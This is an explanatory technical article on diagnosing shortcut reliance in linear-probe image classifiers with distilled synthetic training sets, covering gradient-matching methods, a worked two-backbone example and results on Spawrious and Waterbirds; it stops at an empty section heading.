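# Diagnosing shortcut reliance in image classifiers with small synthetic training sets

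## Shortcuts, linear probes and distilled training sets

The labelled images used to train a classifier usually contain several properties that predict the label, and the classifier may come to depend on one that its developers did not intend, such as the background behind an animal. Researchers call this shortcut reliance and have several ways of testing for it. A recent one uses dataset distillation, which compresses a large set of training images into a handful of synthetic ones. Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, suggested that the synthetic images can also help explain why a model fails. If the image for a class shows a background where the object should be, the model that produced it may rely on backgrounds.

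In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated photographs of four dog breeds and tied each breed to a landscape. In one of the harder training sets, bulldogs usually stand in jungle, dachshunds on mountains, labradors in snow and corgis in desert. This pairing holds for 97% of the images in one part of the training data and 87% in the other. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet50, a standard network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, on these images in the ordinary way. Networks trained like this are right 98 to 99% of the time on new pictures with the same pairings. When every breed was shown in another breed's landscape, accuracy fell to 71.32%. The mistakes matched the landscape, with bulldogs on mountains classified as dachshunds and dachshunds in snow as labradors. But a classifier that used only the landscape would have got all of these pictures wrong, so the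 network evidently relied only partly on the background and had also learned something about the dogs.

### Correlations in the data and shortcuts in the model

A cue is any property of an image that a classifier can use to predict the label, such as shape, colour or background. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of what the label means. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a model uses to make its predictions. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction, treating spurious correlations as a property of the data and shortcuts as a property of the model.

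The survey also separates two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water than landbirds do. Others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Which correlations count as spurious depends on the task. A classifier meant to sort birds by habitat, for example, should rely on the water rather than the bird's shape.

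Terminology varies a good deal between papers. Lynch and colleagues call a correlated feature spurious only if the classifier perceives it as a feature of the class, so a spurious feature in their sense is a shortcut as defined above. Papers on dataset distillation tend to use the term "dataset bias", which *Exploring the Impact of Dataset Bias on Dataset Distillation* (2024) applies to a property of the data alone.

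In a bias-aligned image, the spurious cue agrees with the label as it usually does in training, like a bulldog in the jungle. In a bias-conflicting image, the cue disagrees with the label, like a bulldog on a mountain. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines bias-aligned images as those that a rule using only the spurious cue would classify correctly, and bias-conflicting images as those it would misclassify.

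Nam and colleagues also showed that a correlation in the training data does not always become a shortcut in the model. They used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour. When 99% of the training images were bias-aligned, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.34% on test images that combined digits and colours evenly, compared with 96.41% for a network whose training images had no link between digit and colour. When the task was to name the colour in the same images, the scores were 99.97% with the link and 100% without it. The digit was now a spurious cue that predicted the colour almost perfectly, but the network barely used it. Their explanation is that networks adopt a spurious cue when it is easier to learn than the intended one, and colour is easier to learn than shape. The link in the data was the same in both tasks, so detecting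 it is not enough to show that a network relies on a shortcut.

### Small classifiers on fixed backbones

Many current vision systems have two parts. The backbone is a large pre-trained network that turns an image $x$ into a vector of numbers $\phi(x)$, called the image's features. The linear probe is a linear classifier that developers train on these features while keeping the backbone fixed. For $c$ classes and $f$ features, the probe consists of a $c \times f$ table of weights $W$ (usually with a constant added for each class), and it predicts the class with the highest score in $W\phi(x)$. With four dog breeds and 768 features, for example, the probe has 3,072 weights to learn, whereas the backbone has millions of weights.

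The reasons for working this way are mostly practical. Most available pictures have no useful labels, so developers train backbones by self-supervision, on tasks that need no hand-labelled classes. For example, OpenAI trained CLIP, one of the best-known backbones, to match pictures to their accompanying text. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (Liu and Du, 2025) puts CLIP's training data at more than 400 million image-text pairs. Few groups could repeat that training, but anyone can download the trained model and fit a probe for their own labels, and the accuracy is good. In the experiments of Cazenavette and colleagues, a probe on the backbone DINO-v2 classified 83% of test images correctly across the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

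In this arrangement, a shortcut can also come from either the backbone's features or the probe's training. A probe can only use what the backbone encodes. If the features encode snow clearly and the shape of a dog's head poorly, a probe trained on labradors in snow will rely on the snow because it has no better feature to use. If the features encode both clearly, whether the probe relies on the snow depends on the training images and on how the developer trains the probe.

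### Dataset distillation

Dataset distillation means optimising a small synthetic training set so that a model trained on it performs nearly as well as one trained on the full data. Some authors call it dataset condensation, and the small set that comes out is the distilled set. The task dates from 2018. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, treated the pixels of the training images as the thing to learn and looked for the set that solves

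$$\mathcal{S}^{*} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{S}} \; \ell\big(\mathcal{T};\, \theta(\mathcal{S})\big),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the real dataset, $\theta(\mathcal{S})$ stands for the weights of a network after training on the synthetic set $\mathcal{S}$, and $\ell$ is the average error of that network on the real images. They reduced the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the plain version of the handwritten digits, to ten. A small network trained on those ten reached 94% accuracy, against 99% with the full data.

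That result holds for one fixed set of starting weights. The images that Wang and colleagues optimised for a single set of weights often looked like random noise, which they attribute to the pixels encoding that particular network as well as the dataset. When they optimised across many random sets of starting weights, the images became more recognisable but the task became harder, and 100 synthetic digits trained a network to about 80% accuracy.

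The size of a distilled training set is usually measured in images per class, the number of synthetic images for each label. Ten synthetic digits, one for each of ten labels, make one image per class. *Distilling Datasets Into Less Than One Image* (2024) gets down to 0.3 images per class by compressing a whole dataset into a single shared poster. The older alternative is to select a few representative real images, but Lei and Tao (2023) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Dataset Distillation* that a real image holds only what the camera recorded. A synthetic image can combine whatever properties help training most, even if the result could not be a real photograph.

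Solving the problem above directly is expensive, and most later work replaces it with something easier. The surveys describe five main families:

- End-to-end optimisation, the original approach, trains a network on the synthetic images, measures its error on real images, and follows that error back through every training step to the pixels.
- Kernel methods swap the network for a kernel regression, whose trained solution has an exact formula, so that there are no training steps to follow back.
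- Gradient matching adjusts the synthetic images until they change a network's weights in the same direction, at each step, as the real images would.
- Trajectory matching does this over a long stretch of training and compares the weights along the way.
- Distribution matching ignores training and makes the features of the synthetic images resemble those of the real ones, in most cases by comparing only their averages, as *Towards Principled Dataset Distillation* (2026) notes.

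Nearly all of this work concerns networks trained from random weights. Cazenavette and colleagues applied distillation to linear probes on fixed, pretrained backbones. Their method, Linear Gradient Matching, optimises synthetic images so that the gradients they produce in a linear probe point in the same direction as those from real data. A DINO-v2 probe trained on one synthetic image per class, 1,000 in all, reached 75% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83% for a probe trained on the full 1.3 million photographs.

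### Using a distilled set as a diagnosis

A person can look through a training set of one image per class in a few minutes, which is part of its appeal. *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019) suggested that distilled images might help to identify what lets networks generalise from so few examples, and in 2025 Cazenavette and colleagues applied this idea to shortcuts. They distilled the dog-breed images with several backbones. The images distilled with DINO-v2 showed abstract but recognisable dogs, while those distilled with MoCo-v3 showed almost nothing recognisable except the landscapes. Probes on MoCo-v3 also did far worse once the landscapes changed. The researchers conclude only that the images "likely reflect the same biases held by the models used to distill them".

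One way to interpret a distilled set is to look at its images. This needs no extra data and might reveal a cue that nobody had thought to test for. But it gives no quantitative measure, and it depends on a person noticing the same cue that the model uses.

One can also train a classifier on the distilled set and test it on shifted images, in which the link between the cue and the label is broken or reversed. The result describes only that classifier, which may depend on the cue much more than one trained on the full data. *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured such a gap on coloured digits, with 95% of the training images bias-aligned. The colour link reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy on unbiased test images by about 4%. For networks trained on distilled sets of ten images per class, it reduced accuracy by more than 50% under each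 of three distillation methods. Inferring the ordinary network's behaviour from the distilled set would therefore have badly overestimated its reliance on colour. Anyone who has a shifted test set can also run the original classifier on it directly.

The remaining possibility is to train a different model on the same images. If a probe on a second backbone also learns the shortcut from images distilled with the first, the cue is present in the pixels in a form that other networks can use, and is less likely to be specific to the first backbone. Cazenavette and colleagues trained probes across backbones in this way, but on ordinary ImageNet classes without planted misleading backgrounds. On a 100-class subset, images distilled with CLIP gave 84.9% accuracy for a CLIP probe and 61.6% for a MoCo-v3 probe, so transfer between some pairs of models loses a fair amount of accuracy even without a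 planted shortcut.

Lei and Tao say distillation began as a data compression technique, and Cazenavette and colleagues give its ultimate goal as shorter training. A probe converges in a few minutes on their distilled sets but can take up to a day on the full data. Diagnosis was a by-product, so the optimisation rewards images that train a probe the way real data would. It does not measure whether a person can recognise the cue, or whether the cues in an image appear in proportion to their weight in a model trained on the full data.

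### What a diagnosis could be about

If a synthetic image for the bulldog class shows mostly jungle, that could reflect the training data, the backbone's features, or one particular trained classifier. Each explanation requires different evidence.

Wang and colleagues wrote that they wanted to understand the intrinsic properties of the training data "rather than a specific trained model". On that view, the jungle in the picture reveals a correlation in the dataset, but a network may not use such a correlation, as the coloured digits showed.

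Cazenavette and colleagues mostly discuss the backbone. Their comparison supports this focus to some extent, because the synthetic images for DINO-v2 and MoCo-v3 came out very different even though the dog photographs were the same. The difference must come from the backbones or from how the optimisation behaves with each.

A developer about to release a product usually cares about the trained classifier, but the synthetic images are weakest as evidence about it. Linear Gradient Matching draws a new random probe at every optimisation step and never uses the probe that the developer trained. Two developers with the same data and backbone would therefore get the same kind of synthetic images even if their classifiers behaved differently. Lynch and colleagues found such differences when they trained a pre-trained ResNet18 on an easier version of their dog images in several ways. Ordinary training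 scored 72.15% after the landscapes changed, and CORAL, a method that penalises differences in the features between parts of the training data, scored 83.85%, although both had scored 98 to 99% before the change. They retrained the whole network and not just a probe, so the size of the gap may differ with fixed backbones. But to judge one classifier from a synthetic image, a developer has to assume that the classifier relies on the same cues as the optimisation, and only a test of the classifier itself can check that.

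## How the synthetic images are made, and which cues they should contain

Linear Gradient Matching starts with one image of random noise per class and adjusts the pixels over 5,000 steps. It compares how the real and synthetic images would change an untrained probe in a single training step, and never trains a probe to the end. This comparison largely determines which cues the synthetic images contain.

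### The algorithm

A classifier learns by gradient descent. The loss measures how wrong its predictions are, and the gradient of the loss says how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Training moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, so two sets of images with the same gradient change the classifier in the same way. In the method of Cazenavette and colleagues, each step has five parts:

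1. Draw a new linear classifier $W$ at random, with one row of weights for each class.
2. Pass a batch of real images and the synthetic images through the fixed backbone $\phi$ and the classifier $W$. Compute the cross-entropy loss for both, $\ell_{\text{real}}$ and $\ell_{\text{syn}}$. For a single image, cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.
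3. Compute the gradients of the two losses with respect to $W$ and write each as one long vector, $g_{\text{real}}$ and $g_{\text{syn}}$.
4. Compute the meta loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}} = 1 - \cos(g_{\text{real}}, g_{\text{syn}})$. It is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.
5. Trace the meta loss back through the gradient calculation, the classifier and the backbone to the synthetic pixels, and change the pixels to reduce it.

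The backbone's weights stay fixed, and only the pixels change. The cosine ignores the length of the gradients, so the synthetic images only have to get the direction right. The method uses a new classifier at every step so that the images don't fit one particular set of weights. The original work by Wang and colleagues used many random starting weights for the same reason.

Distilling ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, takes about 3 hours on one H200, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia. Distilling the full 1,000-class ImageNet takes about 12 hours on four H200s. Loading the real images takes up much of this time. Each step uses 1,000 photographs for ImageNet-100 and 3,000 for ImageNet, to match the size of the synthetic batch with all its altered copies (described below).

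The developer's own classifier plays no part in these steps, so training it for longer, adding regularisation or giving extra weight to bias-conflicting images would not change the synthetic images. On their project page, Cazenavette and colleagues describe the images, fairly modestly, as "partially revealing what and how these models actually see".

### The pyramid, the altered copies and the colours

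Optimising pixels directly tends to produce fine, noise-like patterns that work on one backbone but are much less useful on others. Cazenavette and colleagues take several measures to reduce this problem.

They store each synthetic image as a pyramid, a stack of nine images whose sizes double from a single pixel up to 256 × 256. Before each step they enlarge every level $P_r$ to full size, add the levels together and squash the sum into the range of valid pixel values:

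$$X = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{256}(P_r)\Big).$$

The optimisation starts with the one-pixel level, which can only set an overall colour. It adds a finer level every 200 steps, with the finest added after 1,600 steps. This lets broad areas of colour and large shapes form before fine texture is possible.

At each step the researchers also make randomly altered copies of every synthetic image, ten by default and three for the full ImageNet. They flip the copies horizontally, crop and resize them, and add noise. All the copies together have to produce the right gradient, so a pattern doesn't help if it works only at one exact position or if a little noise destroys it.

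The third measure is intended to keep out colour biases that come from the backbone. The red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in ordinary photographs, so the images are optimised in a colour space whose three channels are uncorrelated, then converted back with a fixed linear transformation.

The measures were removed one at a time on ImageNet-100 to test how much each contributes. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on one synthetic image per class, averaged over four backbones.

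| Measure removed | Probe on the same backbone | Probe on the other backbones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 77.8% |
| Decorrelated colours | 86.5% | 76.4% |
| Pyramid | 85.7% | 67.1% |
| Altered copies | 68.6% | 33.3% |

The altered copies matter most by far. Removing the pyramid makes little difference on the backbone that produced the images but lowers scores on the others by more than ten points, which suggests that the pyramid does suppress patterns specific to one backbone.

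The same settings can affect which cues a person finds in the images. Random flips make it hard to preserve a cue that depends on left and right, and random crops often cut off a small mark in a corner, such as a photographer's signature. The settings can also affect brightness. In *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching*, Xia, Du and colleagues (2026) worked from an earlier version of the method in which the added noise had a mean of 0.5 instead of 0. They report that this made the synthetic images darker, because the optimisation had to compensate for the brighter noise. A dark image in such a set would therefore not be evidence that the photographs of that class are dark.

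### What the gradient contains

Averaged over a batch of $B$ images, the cross-entropy loss has the following gradient with respect to $W$:

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} e_i\,\phi(x_i)^{\top}, \qquad e_i = p_i - y_i.$$

Here $p_i$ lists the classifier's probability for each class on image $i$, and $y_i$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The sum adds up each image's features multiplied by the classifier's error $e_i$ on that image. Similarly, for whole networks, *Dataset Condensation via Efficient Synthetic-Data Parameterization* (2022) treats gradient matching as matching average features, weighted by how sensitive the loss is to them.

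Suppose now that there are two classes of equal size and that the weights in $W$ are close to zero. Every score is then close to zero, and the classifier gives each class a probability of about ½ whatever the image shows. In the row of the gradient for class 1, each image of class 1 has an error of −½ and each image of class 2 has an error of +½. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of the two classes, the two rows come to

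$$g_1 \approx \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_2 - \mu_1), \qquad g_2 \approx \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_1 - \mu_2).$$

The gradient contains only the difference between the class averages. For the synthetic images $s_1$ and $s_2$ to match it, $\phi(s_1) - \phi(s_2)$ must point in the same direction as $\mu_1 - \mu_2$. A cue should therefore appear in the images to the extent that it separates the class averages in the backbone's feature space.

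With $C$ classes of equal size, the row for class $c$ becomes $(\bar{\mu} - \mu_c)/C$, where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average over all classes. Anything that all classes share cancels out. If every image in a dataset shows a dog on grass, the grass should have no effect on the gradient. Older methods that match the gradient separately for each class lack this cancellation. *Dataset Condensation with Contrastive Signals* (2022) showed that features common to all classes can then dominate the synthetic images and displace the features that distinguish the classes. *C²TC* (2026) describes earlier distribution matching as also using class averages, but making the synthetic averages equal to the real ones without comparing differences between classes.

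The derivation does not fix the length of the difference between $s_1$ and $s_2$, because moving them further apart along the same line does not change the cosine. This may help explain why, on a small set of fruit classes, Cazenavette and colleagues found that the synthetic images mostly lie at the edge of their class in feature space or outside it. They suggest that the images concentrate highly discriminative features. A synthetic image could then show a cue more strongly than any photograph in the dataset, so the cue's strength in the image is a poor measure of its strength in the data.

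### How good the approximation is

The derivation assumed weights near zero, but Cazenavette and colleagues describe the initialisation in two different ways. In the main text, they say they draw each weight from a standard normal distribution, which has a standard deviation of 1. In the appendix, they say they use the default initialisation of the software library PyTorch, which draws weights evenly from a small interval around zero, about −0.036 to 0.036 for 768 features.

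If each feature has a typical size of about 1, standard normal weights produce scores with a standard deviation of about 28. The classifier would then give nearly all the probability to one random class, and the approximation would fail at any single step. PyTorch's default initialization produces scores with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the probabilities for two classes typically stay between 0.3 and 0.7. This fits the assumption only roughly, but much better than standard normal weights do.

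Over many random draws, the average gradient equals the difference between the class averages under either initialisation, because random classifiers favour no class on average. With larger weights, the gradient at a single step also depends on how the features vary together across images, and the approximation ignores this dependence.

Xia and colleagues derived the same formula independently and tested it. They give the random weights of Linear Gradient Matching a standard deviation of 0.01, which is a third version of how these weights are described, and show that the predicted probabilities then stay close to $1/C$. The gradient becomes a vector from the average of one class to the average of all the others, which they call a flow.

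They then distilled ImageNet-100 in three ways: with new random weights at every step, with the same weights throughout, and with the formula instead of weights. The random classifiers evidently contribute very little. Whichever backbone was used for distillation, the three accuracies, each averaged over probes on four backbones, differed by at most 0.8 percentage points. Images distilled with DINO-v2, for instance, gave 78.9%, 78.4% and 78.4%, respectively.

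Their own method, statistical flow matching, goes further. It computes the class averages once over the whole dataset and fixes the target for class $c$ as

$$\mathcal{F}^{*}_c = \mu_{\text{others}} - \mu_c,$$

where $\mu_{\text{others}}$ is the average over the images of all other classes. It then adjusts the synthetic images until their own differences point in the same directions. With a single altered copy per image, this gave an average accuracy of 87.7% on ImageNet-100. Linear Gradient Matching gave 83.5% with one copy and 87.2% with ten. In a comparison using the backbone EVA-02, statistical flow matching with one copy took 18 minutes and 16 GB of GPU memory, and Linear Gradient Matching with ten copies took 80 minutes and 165 GB.

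This is fairly strong evidence for the derivation. If the gradients contained something important beyond the class averages, discarding it should have lowered accuracy. But the experiments used ImageNet, some of its subsets, and collections of dog breeds and bird species, without planted shortcuts. Xia and colleagues' theoretical argument also assumes a fairly large number of classes, such as 100, whereas tests for shortcuts often have two or four. With so few classes, the approximation depends only on the weights being small.

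The real batches in such tests are also small. With four classes and ten copies each, a step uses 40 real images, or about ten per class. If 95% of the training images are bias-aligned, ten random images of a class will all be bias-aligned about 60% of the time.

### A worked example with two backbones

The consequences for shortcuts are easiest to see with invented numbers. The following example is an illustration and not a published result.

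A simple example has two classes, +1 and −1, and a backbone that turns each image into two features. The shape feature is always $+a$ for the positive class and $-a$ for the negative class. The background feature is $+b$ or $-b$, and its sign matches the class in 95% of the training images. The sizes of $a$ and $b$ reflect how strongly the backbone encodes each property. Backbone A encodes mostly shape, with $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, and backbone B encodes mostly background, with $a = 1$ and $b = 4$.

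In the positive class, the shape averages $a$ and the background averages $0.95b - 0.05b = 0.9b$. The negative class has the same averages with opposite signs, so the difference between the classes points along $(a, 0.9b)$. The two synthetic images have to lie along this direction, and a probe trained on them will have weights that point the same way. The probe scores an image by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. A positive score is correct for a bias-conflicting image of the positive class, which has features $(a, -b)$.

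| | Backbone A | Backbone B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the synthetic images | (4, 0.9) | (1, 3.6) |
| Score of a bias-conflicting image, probe trained on the synthetic images | 16 − 0.9 = 15.1 | 1 − 14.4 = −13.4 |
| Direction of the weights, probe trained on the full data | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The synthetic images for backbone B contain mostly background, and a probe trained on them misclassifies bias-conflicting images. Someone who saw either result would conclude that classifiers on backbone B rely on the background.

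A probe trained on the full data does not rely on the background. When a straight line can separate the classes, long training with cross-entropy moves a linear probe towards the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training images. On backbone B, the positive class has images at $(1, 4)$ and $(1, -4)$, and the negative class has images at $(-1, -4)$ and $(-1, 4)$. The maximum-margin boundary separates them by shape alone and gives the background a weight of zero, so the diagnosis for backbone B is a false alarm. A single bias-conflicting image would be enough to produce this boundary, so the rarity of such images makes no difference here.

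The error term $p_i - y_i$ in the gradient explains the discrepancy. In an untrained probe, every image has an error of the same size, and the bias-conflicting images, which make up 5% of the data, only lower the average background feature from $b$ to $0.9b$. As training continues, the errors on the bias-aligned images shrink, while the bias-conflicting images that the probe still gets wrong keep a large error. These images come to dominate the gradient and push the weights towards shape. Linear Gradient Matching draws a new, untrained classifier at every step, so it never uses gradients from this later phase of training.

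If all the training images are bias-aligned, the false alarm disappears. Backbone B then maps the training images only to $(1, 4)$ and $(-1, -4)$. The difference between the averages points along $(1, 4)$, and so do the weights of the maximum-margin classifier. Both probes give a bias-conflicting image a score of $1 - 16 = -15$, so the shortcut diagnosis from the synthetic images is correct.

This example suggests that a distilled set should represent a classifier's reliance on a spurious cue faithfully when the correlation in the training data is total, but raise false alarms when the correlation is merely strong. The synthetic images would look nearly identical in the two cases, because their direction changes only from $(1, 3.6)$ to $(1, 4)$ as the correlation goes from strong to total, while the classifier trained on the full data goes from ignoring the background to depending on it.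 Cui and colleagues' results on coloured digits fit this prediction, since the distilled sets greatly exaggerated the effect of colour at 95% alignment. However, they used networks trained from scratch and other distillation methods.

### When the prediction could fail

The example assumes that training continues to convergence. After one training step, a probe on the full data for backbone B has weights along $(1, 3.6)$, the same direction as the probe trained on the synthetic images. With more training, the weight on the background settles near 0.37, while the weight on shape keeps growing ever more slowly. The probe classifies bias-conflicting images correctly only when the weight on shape is more than four times the weight on the background. If a developer stops training before that point, the classifier has a real shortcut and the alarm would be correct.

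Probes in experiments can end up anywhere along this path. Cazenavette and colleagues train theirs for up to 1,000 passes through the data at a very low learning rate, stopping early if test accuracy has not improved for 50 passes.

The example also has no noise, so all images of a class have exactly the same shape feature. Suppose instead that both features of backbone B vary randomly around their values with a standard deviation of $s$, and that the developer fits the probe by least squares. When the features vary independently within each class, least squares weights each one by its difference between the classes divided by its variance within a class. As $s$ grows, shape becomes less reliable and the probe uses the background more. Once $s$ exceeds about 0.48, the alarm that was false without noise becomes correct, because the probe misclassifies a typical bias-conflicting image even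 though the background is misleading in 5% of the training images.

Noise can also cause the synthetic images to miss a shortcut when the correlation is total. Suppose the shape feature averages ±4 with a standard deviation of 4 within each class, while a photographer's signature produces a feature of ±1 with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The difference between the class averages points along $(4, 1)$, so the synthetic images would show mostly shape. A least-squares probe on the full data would weight shape and the signature in the ratio 0.25 to 100. It would rely almost entirely on the signature because that feature, though fainter, varies much less within each class.

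The maximum-margin argument also covers only the two-feature case. With 768 real features, a probe might fit the few bias-conflicting images in its training data by using incidental details of those images, without learning the object's shape. It would then still fail on new bias-conflicting images.

### A closed-form alternative

The false alarm in the example arises because the method uses only untrained probes. *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes CLP-DD, a method that computes a fully trained probe at every step. Its main purpose was to save computation.

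Their starting point is that some linear classifiers need no step-by-step training. Ridge regression fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights, and its solution has an exact formula. If $X$ holds the features of the $N$ synthetic images, one image per row, and $Y$ holds their labels, the weights are

$$W^{*} = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y = X^{\top}(XX^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}Y,$$

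where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The two forms give the same weights. The one on the right is cheaper when there are fewer synthetic images than features. With one image for each of 100 classes and 768 features, it requires inverting a 100 × 100 table of numbers instead of a 768 × 768 one.

Each of the 4,000 steps of CLP-DD goes as follows:

1. Pass the synthetic images through the fixed backbone to get their features $X$.
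2. Compute the probe $W^{*}$ that these features produce.
3. Take a batch of real images, four per class by default, and compute their features.
4. Measure the cross-entropy loss of $W^{*}$ on the real images, after dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.07, which makes the predicted probabilities sharper.
5. Trace this loss back through the ridge formula and the backbone to the synthetic pixels, and change the pixels to reduce it.

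The final loss matters as well as the formula. When Peng and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with squared error on the real images, average accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 85.0% to 82.1%.

Like Linear Gradient Matching, CLP-DD does not use the developer's own classifier. But it trains a probe on the synthetic images and tests it on real images at every step. The gradient of the loss again weights each real image by the error on it, in this case the trained probe's error, so bias-conflicting images that the probe gets wrong have a large influence on the next change to the pixels.

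In the example of backbone B, synthetic images along $(1, 3.6)$ would produce a probe with almost no error on the bias-aligned images and a very large error on the 5% that are bias-conflicting, so the optimisation would replace background with shape. With the default settings of CLP-DD and synthetic features about as long as the real ones, the best direction is roughly $(1, 0.1)$, which is mostly shape. A probe trained on such images classifies the bias-conflicting images correctly, as does the probe trained on the full data. If all training images were bias-aligned, none would produce a large error, and the synthetic images would keep their background.

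In theory, CLP-DD should therefore raise fewer false alarms when the correlation is strong but not total. This is an inference from the example, since Peng and colleagues evaluate the method by accuracy, running time and memory use and do not propose it as a diagnostic. On the full ImageNet with DINO-v2, it reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for Linear Gradient Matching with three altered copies, and it ran about 14 times faster and used an eighth of the memory.

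Two of their other findings make it less attractive for diagnosis. The synthetic images are highly textured and do not resemble natural photographs, so a person may be unable to recognise any cue in them. They are also much more specific to the backbone used to make them. With images distilled from ImageNet-100 using DINO-v2, a DINO-v2 probe reached 89.2% accuracy, but three other backbones averaged only 50.9%. Images from Linear Gradient Matching averaged 80.9% on the same three. Training a second backbone on the images would therefore be a weak check on whether they contain a shortcut.

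The evidence on actual shortcuts is also less favourable than the example suggests. On the dog photographs with misleading landscapes, CLP-DD's average accuracy was about the same as that of Linear Gradient Matching with altered copies. Peng and colleagues caution that distillation may retain the backbone's biases, and they leave objectives designed for robustness to future work.

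## Experiments with misleading backgrounds on pre-trained backbones

Cazenavette and colleagues tested their synthetic images on two datasets with misleading backgrounds, Spawrious, which contains dog photographs made by Lynch and colleagues, and Waterbirds, which has two classes of birds. They used four backbones to distil each dataset to one image per class, then trained probes on the synthetic images and measured the probes' accuracy. On Spawrious, these accuracies rank the backbones correctly, but so do the accuracies of probes trained on one randomly chosen photograph per breed. Any advantage of the synthetic images must therefore come from inspecting them visually.

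### How complete the pairings are

Lynch and colleagues made the Spawrious pictures with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion and used a captioning model to discard pictures without a dog. They built six versions, which differ in how they pair breeds with landscapes. Cazenavette and colleagues do not name the version they used, but the pairings they list match One-to-One Hard. Peng and colleagues, who used the same data in 2026, name that version.

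| Breed | Usual landscape in training | Exceptions in training | Landscape in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Beach | Mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Beach | Snow |
| Labrador | Snow | Beach | Desert |
| Corgi | Desert | Beach | Jungle |

The dog appears in its breed's usual landscape in 97% of one part of the training data and 87% of the other, or 92% overall if the parts are equally large, although Cazenavette and colleagues write that each breed has its own unique environment. The remaining pictures all show a beach, which is equally common for every breed, so they are neutral rather than bias-conflicting, and no training picture shows a dog in another breed's landscape. Every test picture shows a dog in another breed's landscape, so a classifier that used only the landscape would score 0%, against 25% for random guessing.

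The Waterbirds training set includes bias-conflicting images. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (oceans and lakes) or land backgrounds (bamboo and broadleaf forests). In training, 95% of each class appears on the matching background, while in the test set each class is split evenly between land and water. These proportions come from *ExMap* (2024), a paper on another method for dealing with spurious correlations.

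| | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 | 4,795 |
| Test | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 | 5,794 |

A classifier that used only the background would get half of the test images right. There are also about three landbirds for every waterbird, and this imbalance affects the results.

Neither dataset pairs background and class perfectly, so both could produce the false alarm from the earlier two-backbone example. There, the synthetic images show the background although a fully trained probe ignores it. The beach pictures in that example have the same effect as bias-conflicting images, because a probe can classify them only by the dog. Whether a false alarm occurs depends on how the probe trained on the full data behaves.

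### Accuracy on Spawrious

The four backbones, CLIP, DINO-v2, EVA-02 and MoCo-v3, are all ViT-B vision transformers, so differences in size can't explain the results. For comparison, Cazenavette and colleagues trained probes on one real photograph per class, chosen in three ways. The centroid baseline uses the photograph whose features lie closest to the class average. The neighbour baseline uses the one closest to the synthetic image, and the random baseline averages over ten random choices. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the spread between runs after the ± sign.

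| Training images for the probe | DINO-v2 | CLIP | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 78.1 ± 0.1 | 50.4 ± 0.3 | 50.1 ± 0.4 | 35.8 ± 0.0 | 53.6 |
| Distilled | 80.8 ± 3.1 | 43.1 ± 6.4 | 36.5 ± 3.1 | 32.7 ± 2.3 | 48.3 |
| Neighbour | 76.9 ± 1.2 | 41.7 ± 4.6 | 40.7 ± 2.7 | 33.0 ± 3.4 | 48.1 |
| Centroid | 80.2 ± 2.7 | 44.8 ± 5.0 | 38.1 ± 3.3 | 30.5 ± 1.6 | 48.4 |
| Random | 68.1 ± 8.1 | 46.2 ± 4.4 | 33.3 ± 5.3 | 31.8 ± 2.5 | 44.9 |

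The paper's running text gives slightly different full-data results, 81% for DINO-v2 and 37% for MoCo-v3. The figure caption gives 78% and 36%, which match the table. The 81% could be DINO-v2's distilled result, but no MoCo-v3 result in the table rounds to 37%, so both numbers in the text may come from an earlier round of experiments. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument.

Results differ greatly between backbones. A plain probe on DINO-v2 nearly matches the 80.40% that Lynch and colleagues reached on the same version of the dataset with the best of the six training methods they tried on a ResNet50. A probe on MoCo-v3 does only about 11 points better than guessing.

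A probe might score low on Spawrious because it relies on the landscape or because the backbone is bad at telling dogs apart. The paper gives no accuracy for Spawrious pictures with the training landscapes, which would have settled this. However, a MoCo-v3 probe trained on the full Stanford Dogs data, which consists of ordinary photographs of 120 breeds, reached 72.3%. Its features evidently contain a good deal of information about breeds, so the landscapes are the most likely reason it failed on Spawrious, which has only four breeds. The same comparison suggests that EVA-02 has a problem with backgrounds too, since it beat CLIP on Stanford Dogs by 82.6% to 76.9% but did no better on Spawrious.

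### What the real photographs show

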